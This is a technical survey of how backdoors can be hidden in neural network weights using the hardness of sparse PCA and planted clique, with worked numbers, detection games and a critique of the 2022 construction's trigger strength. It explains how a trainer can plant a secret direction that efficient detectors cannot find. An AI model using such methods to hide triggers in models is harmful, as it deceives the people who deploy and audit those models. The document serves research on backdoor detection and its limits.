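# Sparse PCA and other hard statistical problems as hiding places for backdoors in neural networks

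## Backdoors in neural networks and what "undetectable" means

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows a secret change the model's output on chosen inputs. This is a risk whenever one party trains a model and another relies on it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or refuses the loan. The bank can check its accuracy on applications kept back from the training data, but these represent only typical customers. Suppose a particular change to the last digits of the requested amount always produces an approval. Almost no genuine application contains this change, so the classifier still passes the accuracy test,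 and the company can sell the method to anyone who wants a loan.

The bank might then examine every number in the network. For some kinds of network, even this won't reveal the backdoor unless the bank can solve a statistical problem for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. One such problem is sparse PCA detection, which means deciding whether random vectors have extra variance along some unknown direction with few non-zero entries.

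### What a network computes

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, has a list of numbers called weights, one for each number in its input. It multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the products. This sum is the inner product of the weight vector w and the input x, written ⟨w, x⟩. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With weights (0.5, −1, 2), the input (2, 1, 1) gives 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, so the activation is 2. The input (0, 3, 1) gives 0 − 3 + 2 = −1, so the activation is 0.

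A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same input. If the input has d numbers and the layer has n neurons, the layer has n weight vectors of length d, and its n activations become the input of the next layer. Each weight vector affects only one neuron in its layer, so an attacker can alter a few neurons without changing the others in that layer. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible label, and the classifier outputs the label with the largest logit. A yes-or-no classifier like the bank's can use a single score and a threshold instead.

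Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce errors on labelled examples. Some simpler methods keep the first layer's random weights fixed and train only the later layers. Few people would deploy such a network today, but it appeals to theorists because, when it is trained honestly, the distribution of its first-layer weights has an exact formula.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

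Even a classifier that nobody has tampered with can have adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give the wrong label. Anyone with a copy of the model can search for them.

In the definition of Goldwasser and colleagues, a dishonest trainer runs a procedure that outputs a classifier and a key to its backdoor. A second procedure takes an input and the key and returns a nearby input that the classifier labels the opposite way. The change it makes is the trigger. Undetectable backdoors complicate efforts to certify that a model is robust. If a training method guarantees classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output, then there is a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell the two classifiers apart.

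Goldwasser and colleagues also argue that their triggers are smaller than natural adversarial examples. A general geometric argument puts a typical input in d dimensions within a distance of about √d of a point with another label, whereas their triggers move the input only about d^ε for some small ε. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, the distances are 100 and 10. But the geometric argument holds for any classifier, so it is weak evidence of what a clever outsider can do with one particular network. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) define backdoor strength as the ratio of what the holder of the secret can achieve to what an efficient outsider can achieve without it. A strength above one means the secret gives an advantage. For one of the 2022 constructions, which hides a periodic signal in the weights, they report a strength below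 one, so an outsider can do better than the holder of the secret even if the backdoor is undetectable.

### Where a trainer can interfere

The most familiar way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of a traffic-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a sticker on it. The attacker only has to add some stickered signs with the wrong label to the training set, and the classifier learns the backdoor through ordinary training.

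The random numbers used in training are a less obvious route for planting a backdoor. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random number generator. The company could therefore give the bank a cryptographic proof that it ran exactly the right program, and the backdoor would still be there, unless the bank also had some assurance about where the random numbers came from.

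Finally, an attacker can edit the finished weights. This requires no role in training, since anyone can download a clean model, alter it and upload it to a public repository such as Hugging Face. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) divides the routes more finely. It separates the labels of poisoned data from training inputs that the attacker has optimised against the secret, and adds two channels that operate only when the model runs: a secret supplied with the input, and an outside service that the model queries. This matters because the channels differ in what they can hide. The backdoors based on sparse PCA use the random numbers or the finished weights.

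### The detection game

Papers on backdoors long called an attack "undetectable" if a handful of published detectors had missed it, and the next detector would then catch it. Cryptographers avoid this problem by defining a game and requiring that every efficient algorithm lose it. Choudhary and colleagues define the game as follows.

1. A referee fixes a clean reference, meaning a distribution of honest models.
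2. The referee draws a model from the clean reference and flips a fair coin. On heads the model stays as it is. On tails the referee runs the attack on it.
3. The referee hands the result to a distinguisher, an algorithm that examines the model and guesses whether it is clean or backdoored.
4. The distinguisher's advantage is |2p − 1|, where p is its probability of guessing right.

Coin-flipping gives p = 1/2 and an advantage of 0, while a distinguisher that is always right has an advantage of 1. Apart from its sign, the advantage equals the share of backdoored models that the distinguisher flags minus the share of clean models that it flags. A detector that flags 70 per cent of backdoored models and 40 per cent of clean ones is right 65 per cent of the time and has an advantage of 0.3. A detector that flags everything catches every backdoor but has an advantage of 0. Results on backdoored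 models are therefore not enough to judge a detector, but Pichler and colleagues observe that the results reported for almost all defences cover only those models and omit false alarms.

Choudhary and colleagues give the distinguisher the data distribution and the attack algorithm, and withhold only the attacker's random choices, the trigger and the target label. The distinguisher must be efficient, meaning its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model.

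Pichler and colleagues prove a different kind of impossibility, which concerns universal detectors, meaning those that work without knowing the attack. They show that when there are infinitely many possible training examples, every such detector does no better than random guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. Each attack may still have a detector tailored to it. An undetectable backdoor rules this out for efficient detectors, because it is a single attack that defeats all of them even when it is known in advance.

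The game also concerns only the model, not the inputs it later receives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a different game, in which the defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. A defender who loses the first game may still win the second.

### Access and computing power

A distinguisher with black-box access can send inputs to the model and read the outputs. With white-box access, it receives the model's full description, including every weight. Both terms refer to the distinguisher's access, not to what the attacker controls.

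Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues is undetectable with black-box access but is not designed to be undetectable with white-box access. It adds a small circuit to a classifier that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the circuit takes over the output. Queries will not reveal the backdoor, because finding an input that activates the circuit would require forging a signature. However, anyone who opens the model's file may see the circuit.

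If the distinguisher has unlimited computing time, its best possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored distributions, which is half the total absolute difference between their probabilities. If this distance is close to zero, the backdoor is statistically undetectable, and a faster computer or a better algorithm will not help. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result of this kind for networks whose first layer is a random compressing matrix.

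Computational undetectability is a weaker requirement. It means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two distributions apart, though they may differ enough for an exhaustive search to do so. In sparse PCA, for example, if 30 of 1,000 coordinates carry the planted direction, an exhaustive search has about 10^57 sets of coordinates to try. The protection therefore depends on the conjecture that no efficient algorithm exists, and discovering one would remove it.

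### Vanishing and negligible advantage

Cryptographers usually require the advantage to be negligible, meaning that as the problem size d grows, the advantage eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial in d, such as 1/d, 1/d² or 1/d¹⁰⁰. A vanishing advantage, written o(1), only has to approach zero, however slowly. All three functions below vanish, but only the last is negligible.

| Size d | 1/log₂ d | 1/√d | 2^(−√d) |
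|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.075 | 0.01 | about 10^−30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.001 | about 10^−301 |

The difference between a small advantage and a negligible one matters when a distinguisher can test many models. If a provider's models are made independently and are either all clean or all backdoored, a distinguisher with advantage a on each model can determine which fairly reliably after testing roughly 1/a² of them. For a = 0.05 that is about 400 models, which a large repository might well hold. If the advantage is negligible, no realistic number of models is enough.

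The guarantees based on sparse PCA are the weaker kind. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* for the sparse construction of 2022, although the general definition in the 2022 paper requires a negligible advantage. Choudhary and colleagues explain, when discussing their own theorem, that the hardness of sparse PCA rests on a conjecture about finding planted cliques in random graphs, which gives only a vanishing advantage. Known algorithms for sparse PCA, which are too slow to count as efficient but much faster than brute force, also rule out a negligible bound. For these constructions, "white-box undetectable" therefore has to mean that no efficient distinguisher gains more than a vanishing advantage, even with access to every weight.

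A statement of this form describes what happens as layers grow without limit, so it gives no number for a network of a given size. Reyzin (2019) notes in *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability* that anyone choosing a key length needs to know the exact running time and advantage. A theorem stated in terms of o(1) gives neither for a layer with, say, 512 inputs.

Even statistical undetectability can mean only that a test's advantage tends to zero. Bogdanov and colleagues give a construction in which the total variation distance is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, when the first layer turns n numbers into m. They also give an efficient test with an advantage of this order, which is about 0.1 when the layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100.

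### The choice of clean reference

Take a model with a single weight. A dishonest trainer sets it to 0.49 or 0.51, each with probability one half. Is this detectable?

Suppose dishonest training produces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. The best possible advantage then depends on what honest training produces. If honest training always produces exactly 0.50, a distinguisher can always tell the two apart, so the advantage is 1. If honest training produces 0.49, 0.50 or 0.51 with equal probability, the best distinguisher answers "clean" when it sees 0.50 and "backdoored" otherwise. It catches every dishonest model but wrongly flags two thirds of the honest ones, so its advantage is 1/3. If honest training also produces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, the two distributions are identical and the advantage is 0.

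For a network with a random first layer, the reference is fairly clear because the training algorithm specifies the distribution of that layer's weights. The weights of a trained image classifier have no such specified distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues build a reference by adding random Gaussian noise, called dither, to them. Their backdoored model contains the same kind of noise plus a sparse component, and they prove that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish this combination from the noise alone.

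Eggen and colleagues object that weights with added dither do not follow a naturally occurring distribution. Choudhary and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that the dithered model gives the same label as the original wherever the original decides by a clear margin, so it has no backdoor and any sound detector must accept it. This is right for a detector meant to judge a model's behavior. But the argument helps the attacker less if honest providers never add noise, because a buyer could then reject every model that shows signs of dither without rejecting any honest ones. A buyer who has the original weights could detect the dither by subtracting them from the weights of the supplied model.

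The same difficulty is greater for backdoors that rely on obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) defines undetectability relative to an honest training procedure, as the 2022 paper did. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that in this work the honest models must themselves contain obfuscated circuits. The backdoor is therefore undetectable only among models that people have little reason to build.

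## Sparse PCA: a hidden direction that is hard to find

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. In sparse PCA, the direction has few non-zero entries, so it involves only a few of the measured quantities. When such a direction is weak, the data may contain enough information to reveal it even though no known fast method finds it. An attacker who plants such a direction in a layer's weights treats the layer's n weight vectors as the data and relies on known fast methods failing to find it.

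### Covariance and the two hypotheses

Suppose the data are n vectors of length d whose entries all have mean zero. The variance of an entry is then the average of its square, and the covariance of two entries is the average of their product. The covariance matrix Σ is the d × d table of these numbers, with the variances on the diagonal. It also determines the variance in any direction, since for a data vector x and a unit vector u, the inner product ⟨u, x⟩ has variance uᵀΣu. PCA estimates Σ by averaging over the n vectors, then finds the unit vector along which the estimated variance is largest. This vector is the leading eigenvector of the estimated matrix, and the estimated variance along it is the largest eigenvalue.

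In sparse PCA detection, the n vectors are drawn independently from one of two distributions. Under the null hypothesis, each vector comes from N(0, I), so its d entries are independent standard normal numbers and its variance is 1 in every direction. Under the planted hypothesis, each comes from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is an unknown unit vector with k non-zero entries. Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model. Each planted vector can be written as z + √θ·g·v, where z is drawn from N(0, I) and g is an independent standard normal number, so each contains a different random multiple of the same v. The variance along a unit vector u is 1 + θ⟨u, v⟩², which equals 1 + θ along v and 1 along any direction perpendicular to v.

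If the non-zero entries of v all have size 1/√k, each of the k planted coordinates has variance 1 + θ/k, and each pair of them has covariance θ/k or −θ/k. With θ fixed, a larger k therefore brings the variances closer to 1 and the covariances closer to 0. Someone who knows v can add up all these small effects with one inner product per data vector, but anyone else has to find out which coordinates to combine.

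### Three tests

The sample variance of pure noise along a fixed direction has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/n). A test that tries M directions and keeps the largest sample variance gets a higher value even from noise, about 1 + 2√(log M / n), where log is the natural logarithm. A spike is detectable only if it adds more than 2√(log M / n) to the variance along one of the directions tried. This estimate is rough when log M is as large as n, but it gives the right scaling for all three tests below.

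The simplest test is to check the sample variance of each coordinate separately. The spike adds θ/k to the variance of each planted coordinate, while the largest sampling error across all d coordinates is about √(log d / n), ignoring a factor of 2. The test can therefore detect the spike only when θ is above about k√(log d / n).

The largest eigenvalue is the maximum variance over all unit vectors. There are infinitely many unit vectors, but nearby ones have nearly the same variance, so a collection whose size is exponential in d represents them all, and log M is proportional to d. Since v is among the candidates, the spike contributes its full strength θ, and the limit is about √(d/n). The limit does not depend on k because the test does not use sparsity.

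*Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) recounts the exact form of this limit from random matrix theory. When θ is at most √(d/n), the largest eigenvalue tends to (1 + √(d/n))², the same value as for noise. For larger θ, it tends to (1 + θ)(1 + d/(nθ)), which is greater. For example, when d = n, the largest eigenvalue tends to 4 for both noise and a spike with θ = 0.5, but to 4.5 for a spike with θ = 2.

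Exhaustive search uses the sparsity by going through every possible support, meaning every set of k coordinates, and computing the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix restricted to that set. The number of supports is at most (ed/k)^k, so log M is about k log(ed/k) and the limit is about √(k log(ed/k) / n). Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, prove that this test works, and that no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor when k is well below √d. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the coordinate test needs a spike √k times stronger than exhaustive search does.

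More elaborate fast methods improve on the coordinate test only slightly. Covariance thresholding sets the small entries of the sample covariance matrix to zero before computing its leading eigenvector. With d proportional to n and a constant spike strength, Ding and colleagues report that it finds the support for k up to about √d, while the coordinate test works only up to about √(d / log d). Berthet and Rigollet analyse a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the search over sparse vectors with a convex problem that can be solved in polynomial time. The weakest spike it can detect is again about k√(log d / n). *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (Iakovidis and Pensia, 2026) cuts the time for a related computation from at least d⁴ steps to about d² when k is very small. This makes the relaxation practical for larger d but does not enable it to detect weaker spikes.

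### A numerical example

Take d = n = 10,000 and k = 100.

| Test | Limit on θ, ignoring constants | Value | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates | k√(log d / n) | 3 | 10,000 variances |
| Largest eigenvalue | √(d/n) | 1 | one eigenvalue of a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix |
| Exhaustive search | √(k log(ed/k) / n) | 0.24 | about 10^242 supports |

A spike of θ = 0.5 is large enough for exhaustive search to detect but too small for the fast tests. Each planted coordinate has variance 1.005, but the largest of 10,000 noise variances is about 1.06. The largest eigenvalue is close to 4 with or without the spike. The sample variance along v, however, is about 1.5, 35 standard deviations above what noise would give.

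The constants matter at this size. Restoring the factor of 2 raises the limit for exhaustive search to about 0.5, and a more careful count gives about 0.6, so θ = 0.5 is a borderline case. A spike of 0.7 would be safely detectable in principle and still below 1. The constants in Berthet and Rigollet's theorem are much worse, and with a 5 per cent error rate its guarantee for exhaustive search would start at θ = 4.8. Since the theorem covers only spikes below 1, it proves nothing for these numbers.

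A fast test still has some advantage at θ = 0.5. The tester can add up the squares of all 100 million entries. Noise gives a total of about 100 million with a standard deviation of about 14,000, and the spike adds 5,000 on average. If the tester knows the background variance exactly, a threshold halfway between the two averages has an advantage of about 0.14. With about 50 independently made models, the tester could then tell fairly reliably whether their maker plants spikes.

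This advantage is proportional to θ√(n/d), so it vanishes as the layer grows only if the spike becomes weak compared with √(d/n). Much of the literature on sparse PCA, including the work of Ding and colleagues, concerns strong detection, in which both error rates tend to zero. White-box undetectability is more demanding than ruling out strong detection, because fast tests must do no better than chance in the limit.

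The difference affects how one should state the hardness assumption. Choudhary and colleagues assume that detection is hard for k up to √d and for any θ of smaller order than k√(log d / n). At k = √d, this range includes signals that can be detected from the largest eigenvalue, such as θ = 2 in the example, which is below the coordinate limit of 3. The same conflict persists as d grows. It disappears if k is a smaller power of d, because k√(log d / n) is then far below √(d/n).

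### Between the coordinate test and exhaustive search

Finding the planted direction can also take less work than checking all 10^242 supports. Ding and colleagues give an algorithm that guesses only ℓ of the k planted coordinates and their signs, which requires roughly d^ℓ guesses. A correct guess captures an extra variance of θℓ/k. To stand out, this must exceed the largest chance variation among the guesses, which is about √(ℓ log d / n), so ℓ has to be at least about k² log d / (θ²n). The algorithm is the coordinate test when ℓ = 1 and exhaustive search when ℓ = k.

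In the example with θ = 0.5, ℓ is about 37, which gives about 10^105 sets of coordinates. That is still far too many to search, and at this size the constants could cancel the speedup. The speedup is clearer for large d. Suppose n = d, k = d^0.75 and the spike strength is constant. Exhaustive search then takes time exponential in about d^0.75, while the smarter search takes time exponential in only about d^0.5, which is called subexponential. As k decreases to √d, ℓ shrinks to about log d, and the running time is only slightly more than polynomial. The example has k = √d, so it lies at the edge of the hard region, and a wide safety margin would require a spike strength well below k/√n.

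### Planted clique

Nobody has proved that there is no faster algorithm for sparse PCA. If P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, then a fast algorithm could replace exhaustive search. A proof of hardness would therefore settle the P versus NP problem, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls the biggest open problem in mathematics. The post gives the example of finding a clique of 300 Facebook users, a group who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method for such a task that is much faster than trying every group.

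Berthet and Rigollet note that approximating the largest variance along a k-sparse direction is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices. Even with a proof that P and NP differ, this would show only that some matrices are hard. The matrices in sparse PCA detection are random, and some problems that are hard in the worst case are easy on average. The evidence that detection is hard therefore has to come from another problem with random inputs.

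That problem is planted clique. Start with a random graph on N vertices, where each pair is joined with probability one half. In some graphs, K randomly chosen vertices are also all joined to one another. The task is to decide whether a given graph contains such a planted clique. The largest natural clique in a random graph has about 2 log₂ N vertices, or about 27 for N = 10,000, so brute force can detect a larger planted clique. But no known polynomial-time algorithm works when K is much smaller than √N, which is 100 here. The planted clique conjecture is that no such algorithm exists.

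*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives algorithms that find smaller cliques than earlier algorithms of the same speed, but the size is still a constant multiple of √N. They can find a clique of 0.332√N vertices in about the time it takes to multiply two N × N matrices (N^2.37 by the paper's figure), where earlier methods needed N³. Reducing the multiple to 0.076 raises the time to about N^4.2. The exponent keeps growing as the multiple shrinks, so these results don't refute the conjecture. The protection is weaker for a graph of a fixed size. If the 0.332 limit applied exactly at N = 10,000, it would correspond to a clique of 33 vertices, not far above the 27 that occur naturally.

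### From cliques to sparse directions

Berthet and Rigollet link sparse PCA to the planted clique problem with a reduction, a fast procedure that turns any graph into data for sparse PCA. If a fast test for the hidden direction existed, running it on that data would give a fast test for a planted clique in the graph.

1. Start with a graph of 2m vertices that may contain a clique of K vertices. Choose n vertices at random as columns and m of the remaining ones as rows.
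2. Fill in a table with +1 wherever a row vertex and a column vertex share an edge and −1 wherever they do not.
3. Add rows of random signs until there are d rows, and shuffle them.
4. Multiply each column by a random sign. The n columns are the data vectors.

Without a clique, the entries are independent random signs and the variance is 1 in every direction. With a clique, a fraction of about K/2m of the columns belong to clique vertices, and each of these columns has the same sign in all the clique's rows. Let v have k non-zero entries, each equal to 1/√k, in those rows. The inner product of a clique column with v is ±√k, so its square is k, while for the other columns the square averages 1. The variance along v is therefore about 1 + (k − 1)K/2m.

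If n is proportional to m and K is close to √m, the resulting spike strength is about k/√n, which matches the limit of the fast tests up to logarithmic factors. A fast test that succeeded with spikes weaker than this by even a small power of k would also detect cliques that no known fast algorithm can find.

The data vectors in this argument consist of signs rather than Gaussian numbers, so the theorem applies only to tests that must work for a whole family of distributions. It does not rule out a fast test that exploits the exact Gaussian form. Later reductions produced Gaussian data but, for small k, showed hardness only for spikes below k²/n. With n = d = 10,000 and k = 10, that threshold is 0.01. Even exhaustive search fails below about 0.09, so for these parameters such a result does not establish any gap between fast and slow tests.

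Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, traced the problem to lost structure. A clique shows up in both the rows and the columns of a graph's table of edges, but the structure in sparse PCA data runs only along the coordinates, since the data vectors are independent. Turning the rows of the table directly into data vectors therefore loses half of the clique's structure. The covariance matrix has the sparse pattern in both its rows and its columns, so Brennan and Bresler convert the graph into a sample covariance matrix and then generate Gaussian vectors with that sample covariance.

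This reduction works even under an assumption much weaker than the usual planted clique conjecture. Suppose someone found a fast algorithm for cliques far below √N, but cliques smaller than N^α remained hard for some α below one half. Sparse PCA would still be hard up to about k/√n, provided k is at most about n^(α/3) and d^α.

So for very sparse directions, a clique algorithm would have to be drastically better than current ones to threaten the hardness of sparse PCA. But this range is narrow, since n^(α/3) is only about 5 when n = 10,000, even with α = 1/2. The hardness of finding a direction with 100 non-zero entries depends on the full conjecture.

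For less sparse directions, Brennan and Bresler give a separate reduction that combines random rotations with subsampling. Under the usual planted clique conjecture, detection is hard for spike strengths up to about k/√n when k is below both √n and √d. They prove this for a variant of the spiked covariance model in which the support size and spike strength may vary slightly.

A reduction from planted clique also cannot establish hardness beyond time N^(O(log N)), because searching all sets of slightly more than 2 log₂ N vertices detects the clique in that time. This running time is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

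### Restricted classes of algorithm

One alternative is to prove that whole families of algorithms fail. For planted clique, Kunisky and Mao list such results for the Metropolis process (a random walk through candidate cliques), statistical query algorithms (which use only approximate averages over the data), and sum-of-squares relaxations (a hierarchy of increasingly large convex optimisation problems). They note that the sum-of-squares results do not cover cliques of size just below √N. For sparse PCA, Brennan and Bresler cite statistical query and sum-of-squares lower bounds.

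The most precise results concern low-degree polynomials. A polynomial of degree D in the data is a sum of terms that each multiply at most D entries. Its ability to separate the two hypotheses is measured by the difference between its averages under them, divided by its standard deviation under the null. Ding and colleagues prove that for sparse PCA this ratio stays bounded for every polynomial of degree D when θ is at most k/√(nD) and below about 0.58√(d/n). Up to logarithmic factors, this threshold matches the smallest spike their own search algorithm can detect by guessing ℓ = D coordinates. If low-degree polynomials are a good guide to all algorithms, that search is close to the best possible. In the numerical example the condition holds only up to D = 4, another sign that k = √d is close to the edge.

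Samuel Hopkins turned this guide into a formal conjecture in 2018. The conjecture is roughly that if polynomials of degree slightly above log n fail on a problem, then so does every polynomial-time algorithm, as long as the problem contains some random noise and is symmetric, meaning that relabelling the coordinates makes no difference. The noise rules out methods such as Gaussian elimination, which solve exact equations but fail if a few of the equations contain errors.

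The conjecture is false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a broader version that also predicted longer running times. The paper constructs a symmetric, noisy problem on which polynomials of very high degree have no advantage, yet an algorithm solves it in time n^(O(log n)). A related example uses rectangular tables of data, as sparse PCA does, and has a polynomial-time algorithm, but the example lies outside the conjecture's exact conditions.

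*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted the polynomial-time version. Mao's construction gives each vertex of a graph a hidden string of bits and decides each edge by applying an algebraic rule to two of these strings. Any small set of edges is distributed exactly like fair coin flips, so low-degree polynomials do no better than guessing at detecting the rule. But a test can detect it in about n² steps by multiplying entries of the graph's table and computing the rank of the resulting matrix, even after noise has replaced a small fixed share of the edges. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives a similar example based on noisy equations, but it lacks the symmetry that Hopkins required.

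Most of the counterexamples rely on an error-correcting code built into the data. Sparse PCA has no such code, because its data are Gaussian vectors with multiples of v added. One example from Buhai and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it involves no code, and the ordinary largest eigenvalue succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail. However, the entries in that example are dependent under the null distribution, while those in sparse PCA are independent.

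Buhai and colleagues still regard the failure of low-degree polynomials as evidence of hardness. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) uses "low-degree conjecture" loosely for the belief that such failure reliably indicates hardness for a certain class of problems, but nobody has yet defined that class correctly. Mao concludes that a valid general conjecture needs a further condition. Until someone finds it, the low-degree results for sparse PCA are best read as showing that a large family of natural methods fails. The reductions from planted clique do not depend on Hopkins's conjecture, so its refutation does not affect them.

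### The assumption in late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, requires exponential time in the worst case (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The result shows that long acceptance is only limited evidence that a hardness conjecture is true. It does not produce a fast test for sparse PCA, for which subexponential algorithms already existed.

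The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's results as of 7 October, includes a proof of another hardness conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture. None of its listed titles concerns planted clique or sparse PCA. One entry lowers the exponent for matrix multiplication to at most 9/4, which would reduce the time for Kunisky and Mao's 0.332√N clique algorithm from N^2.37 to about N^2.25 but leave the √N barrier in place.

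For a backdoor, the assumption has to hold for as long as anyone keeps the model. The attacker cannot change weights that other people have already downloaded, so a fast test discovered years later would work on those copies too.

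## A hidden direction in a random one-layer network

The data vectors in sparse PCA detection are Gaussian, and so are the first-layer weights of some simple networks. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues use this match to build a backdoor by drawing a network's weights from the planted hypothesis. They did not try to optimise the construction and ran no experiments, and Eggen and colleagues note that its practical utility remains unverified, so it has to be judged by calculation. The argument that the weights hide the direction holds only if the spike is much weaker than the appendix allows, and someone who knows the direction can then have only a small effect on the network.

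### The honest network and the dishonest one

The honest trainer draws n d-dimensional weight vectors from N(0, I). For an input x, the neuron with weights g has the activation ReLU(⟨g, x⟩). The network averages its n activations and outputs "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold τ. The trainer uses the data only to choose τ. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a reasonable heuristic for choosing a boundary, or as a starting point for further training. They add that the argument also works for a weighted average, provided the weighting is spread over many neurons.

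The dishonest trainer first draws a secret unit vector s, corresponding to v in the previous section, with k non-zero entries. The trainer then draws the weights from N(0, I + θssᵀ) and chooses τ as an honest trainer would. Anyone who knows s can trigger the backdoor by replacing the input x with x + λs, where λ is the length of the trigger, which changes only k coordinates. The trigger is designed only to raise the average, so it can turn a refused loan into an approved one but not the reverse.

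### Why the trigger raises the average

For a fixed input x, the inner product ⟨g, x⟩ varies from neuron to neuron like a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its mean absolute value is σ√(2/π). ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the mean activation is half of this, σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The average over a layer of n neurons differs from this mean by about 0.58σ/√n, which is 0.006 for σ = 1 and n = 10,000.

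In a clean network, σ is the input's length, ‖x‖, and in a backdoored network, σ² = ‖x‖² + θ⟨s, x⟩². Goldwasser and colleagues assume that ordinary inputs have length 1. If such an input is spread evenly over its coordinates, ⟨s, x⟩ is at most √(k/d), or 0.1 for d = 10,000 and k = 100. With θ = 0.5, the spike then raises the average by at most about 0.001, which is less than the chance variation, so the backdoor has no noticeable effect on ordinary inputs.

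Suppose x is orthogonal to s. The triggered input x + λs has squared length 1 + λ², and its inner product with s is λ. So σ² is 1 + λ² in the clean network and 1 + λ²(1 + θ) in the backdoored one. The table gives the results for θ = 0.5 and λ = 2.

| Input | σ², clean | Average, clean | σ², backdoored | Average, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| x + 2s | 5 | 0.89 | 7 | 1.06 |
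| x + 2s, rescaled to length 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.47 |

The trigger raises the backdoored network's average by 0.66 and the clean network's by 0.49. About three quarters of the backdoored network's rise therefore comes from making the input longer, which adding any vector orthogonal to x would do. The spike multiplies the triggered average by √(7/5), or 1.18. This factor cannot exceed √(1 + θ), which is 1.22 here, however long the trigger is.

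The proof sketch in the appendix does not compare the trigger's effect on the backdoored network with its effect on a clean one. It shows that σ is at least λθ in the backdoored network, and concludes that a trigger with λ above about 1/θ pushes the average over the threshold. This is true up to a constant, but the same trigger may also push a clean network over the threshold. With τ = 1, the sketch's example value, the trigger flips a clean network once λ exceeds 2.3, and a backdoored network with θ = 0.5 once λ exceeds 1.9. If θ is below 0.43, every trigger with λ > 1/θ flips both networks.

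A threshold of 1 would also make the classifier useless, since ordinary inputs all have averages near 0.40. To separate them, τ has to be near 0.40. Adding a vector of length 0.4 in almost any direction then raises a clean network's average by about 0.03, roughly five times the variation between ordinary inputs. In the backdoored network, a trigger of length 0.33 along s has the same effect. The trigger can therefore be shorter by a factor of √(1 + θ) for someone who knows the secret.

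The buyer can remove the effect of length by rescaling every input to length 1, as in the last row of the table. The clean average stays at 0.40 and the backdoored average goes up to 0.47, a rise of about twelve times the ordinary variation. This rise does depend on the secret direction s. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, a random direction of the same sparsity shares only about one non-zero coordinate with s, so guessing directions achieves almost nothing.

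### Why the weights hide the direction

Suppose someone had a fast distinguisher for these networks. It would also provide a fast test for sparse PCA:

1. Take the n data vectors from the sparse PCA problem and use them as the first-layer weights.
2. Choose τ from the training data by the honest procedure.
3. Give the finished network to the distinguisher. Answer "planted" if its guess is "backdoored" and "null" if its guess is "clean".

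The finished network has exactly the distribution of an honest one under the null hypothesis and exactly that of a backdoored one under the planted hypothesis, because the dishonest trainer also follows the honest procedure after drawing the weights. The test therefore has the same advantage as the distinguisher and takes only slightly longer to run. If no fast test for sparse PCA has more than a vanishing advantage, no fast distinguisher does either. Goldwasser and colleagues write out this argument for their other white-box construction, and it carries over to this one.

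The argument works because no step after the first uses s. It still holds if the distinguisher sees the training data and the random numbers behind the weights, since the test has both. The backdoored network's threshold and its accuracy on ordinary inputs also cannot differ noticeably from a clean network's, because measuring the difference would be a fast way to detect the spike.

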